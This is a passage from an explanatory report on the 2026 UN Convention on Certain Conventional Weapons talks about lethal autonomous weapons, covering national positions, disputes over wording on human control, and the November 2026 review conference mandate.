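Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on systems that target people. In a statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it supported measures including a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements, and an assurance that only a human can change the mission. Most of these measures give humans control over a class of target, so a human would not have to approve each one. In January, its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had criticized the draft for requiring human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lacked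 it.

The Holy See came closest to making the argument about emotion and wisdom. Its delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV as saying that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", since it involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. The delegate asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings, and on those "whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". The second ban goes further than the argument supports. It would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking a missile launcher if the attack was likely to kill one passer-by, even though the law allows soldiers to make such an attack if the harm is not excessive.

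Ukraine, which was fighting a war with these technologies, took a middle position. It held that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but that control and judgement are not absolute and the rules have to suit real combat. It added that an instrument would work only if states were ready to accept it.

Russia called human control an important element in obeying the law, but said that each state should choose what form that control takes. Türkiye agreed to the experts' report on several conditions. It understood the references to control to mean that the report created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has authorised beforehand, and it opposed using the report as the basis for a binding treaty. Under Türkiye's reading, the commander at the depot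 had exercised all the control that the report requires.

Word order was also an issue. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Britain preferred "control and human judgment", arguing that humans exercise judgement while states put control measures in place for their systems. Türkiye's closing statement and the Chair's later summary used the British order. A timer or a geographic limit set in software could more easily pass as "control" if the word "human" did not come before "control".

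Other provisions were also removed during drafting. The December 2025 draft had restricted these weapons to military objects, and the Red Cross protested in August that a similar restriction had been removed. The December draft had also included a provision that states should refrain from making or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. In another United Nations transcript, from the day before the report's adoption, the Chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph on this subject. He said some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that the law requires human control and judgement, but blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

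### The conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus, but it is not binding. It went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

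The Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews reported that the group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal force, which could include making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press story that WFTV carried.

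Counts of support for new rules vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the parties to the Convention, a majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. A government can vote for "an instrument" and still want one that is not binding, so the larger number is weaker evidence of support for mandatory human control.

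Governments can also reopen the question of non-lethal weapons in the new talks. The December 2025 draft left room to change its description of these weapons later and to exclude some types, and Türkiye noted that the final description also did not rule out different understandings later. A government that wanted to keep its autonomous launchers of rubber bullets or tear gas outside the rules could therefore try again to make the definition depend on what a weapon is designed to do.

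Countries that lose patience with talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could negotiate a separate treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after talks under the Convention had produced only limits on the mines' use. The United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require a human to approve every human target without those three countries' consent, but it would not bind any country that stayed out.
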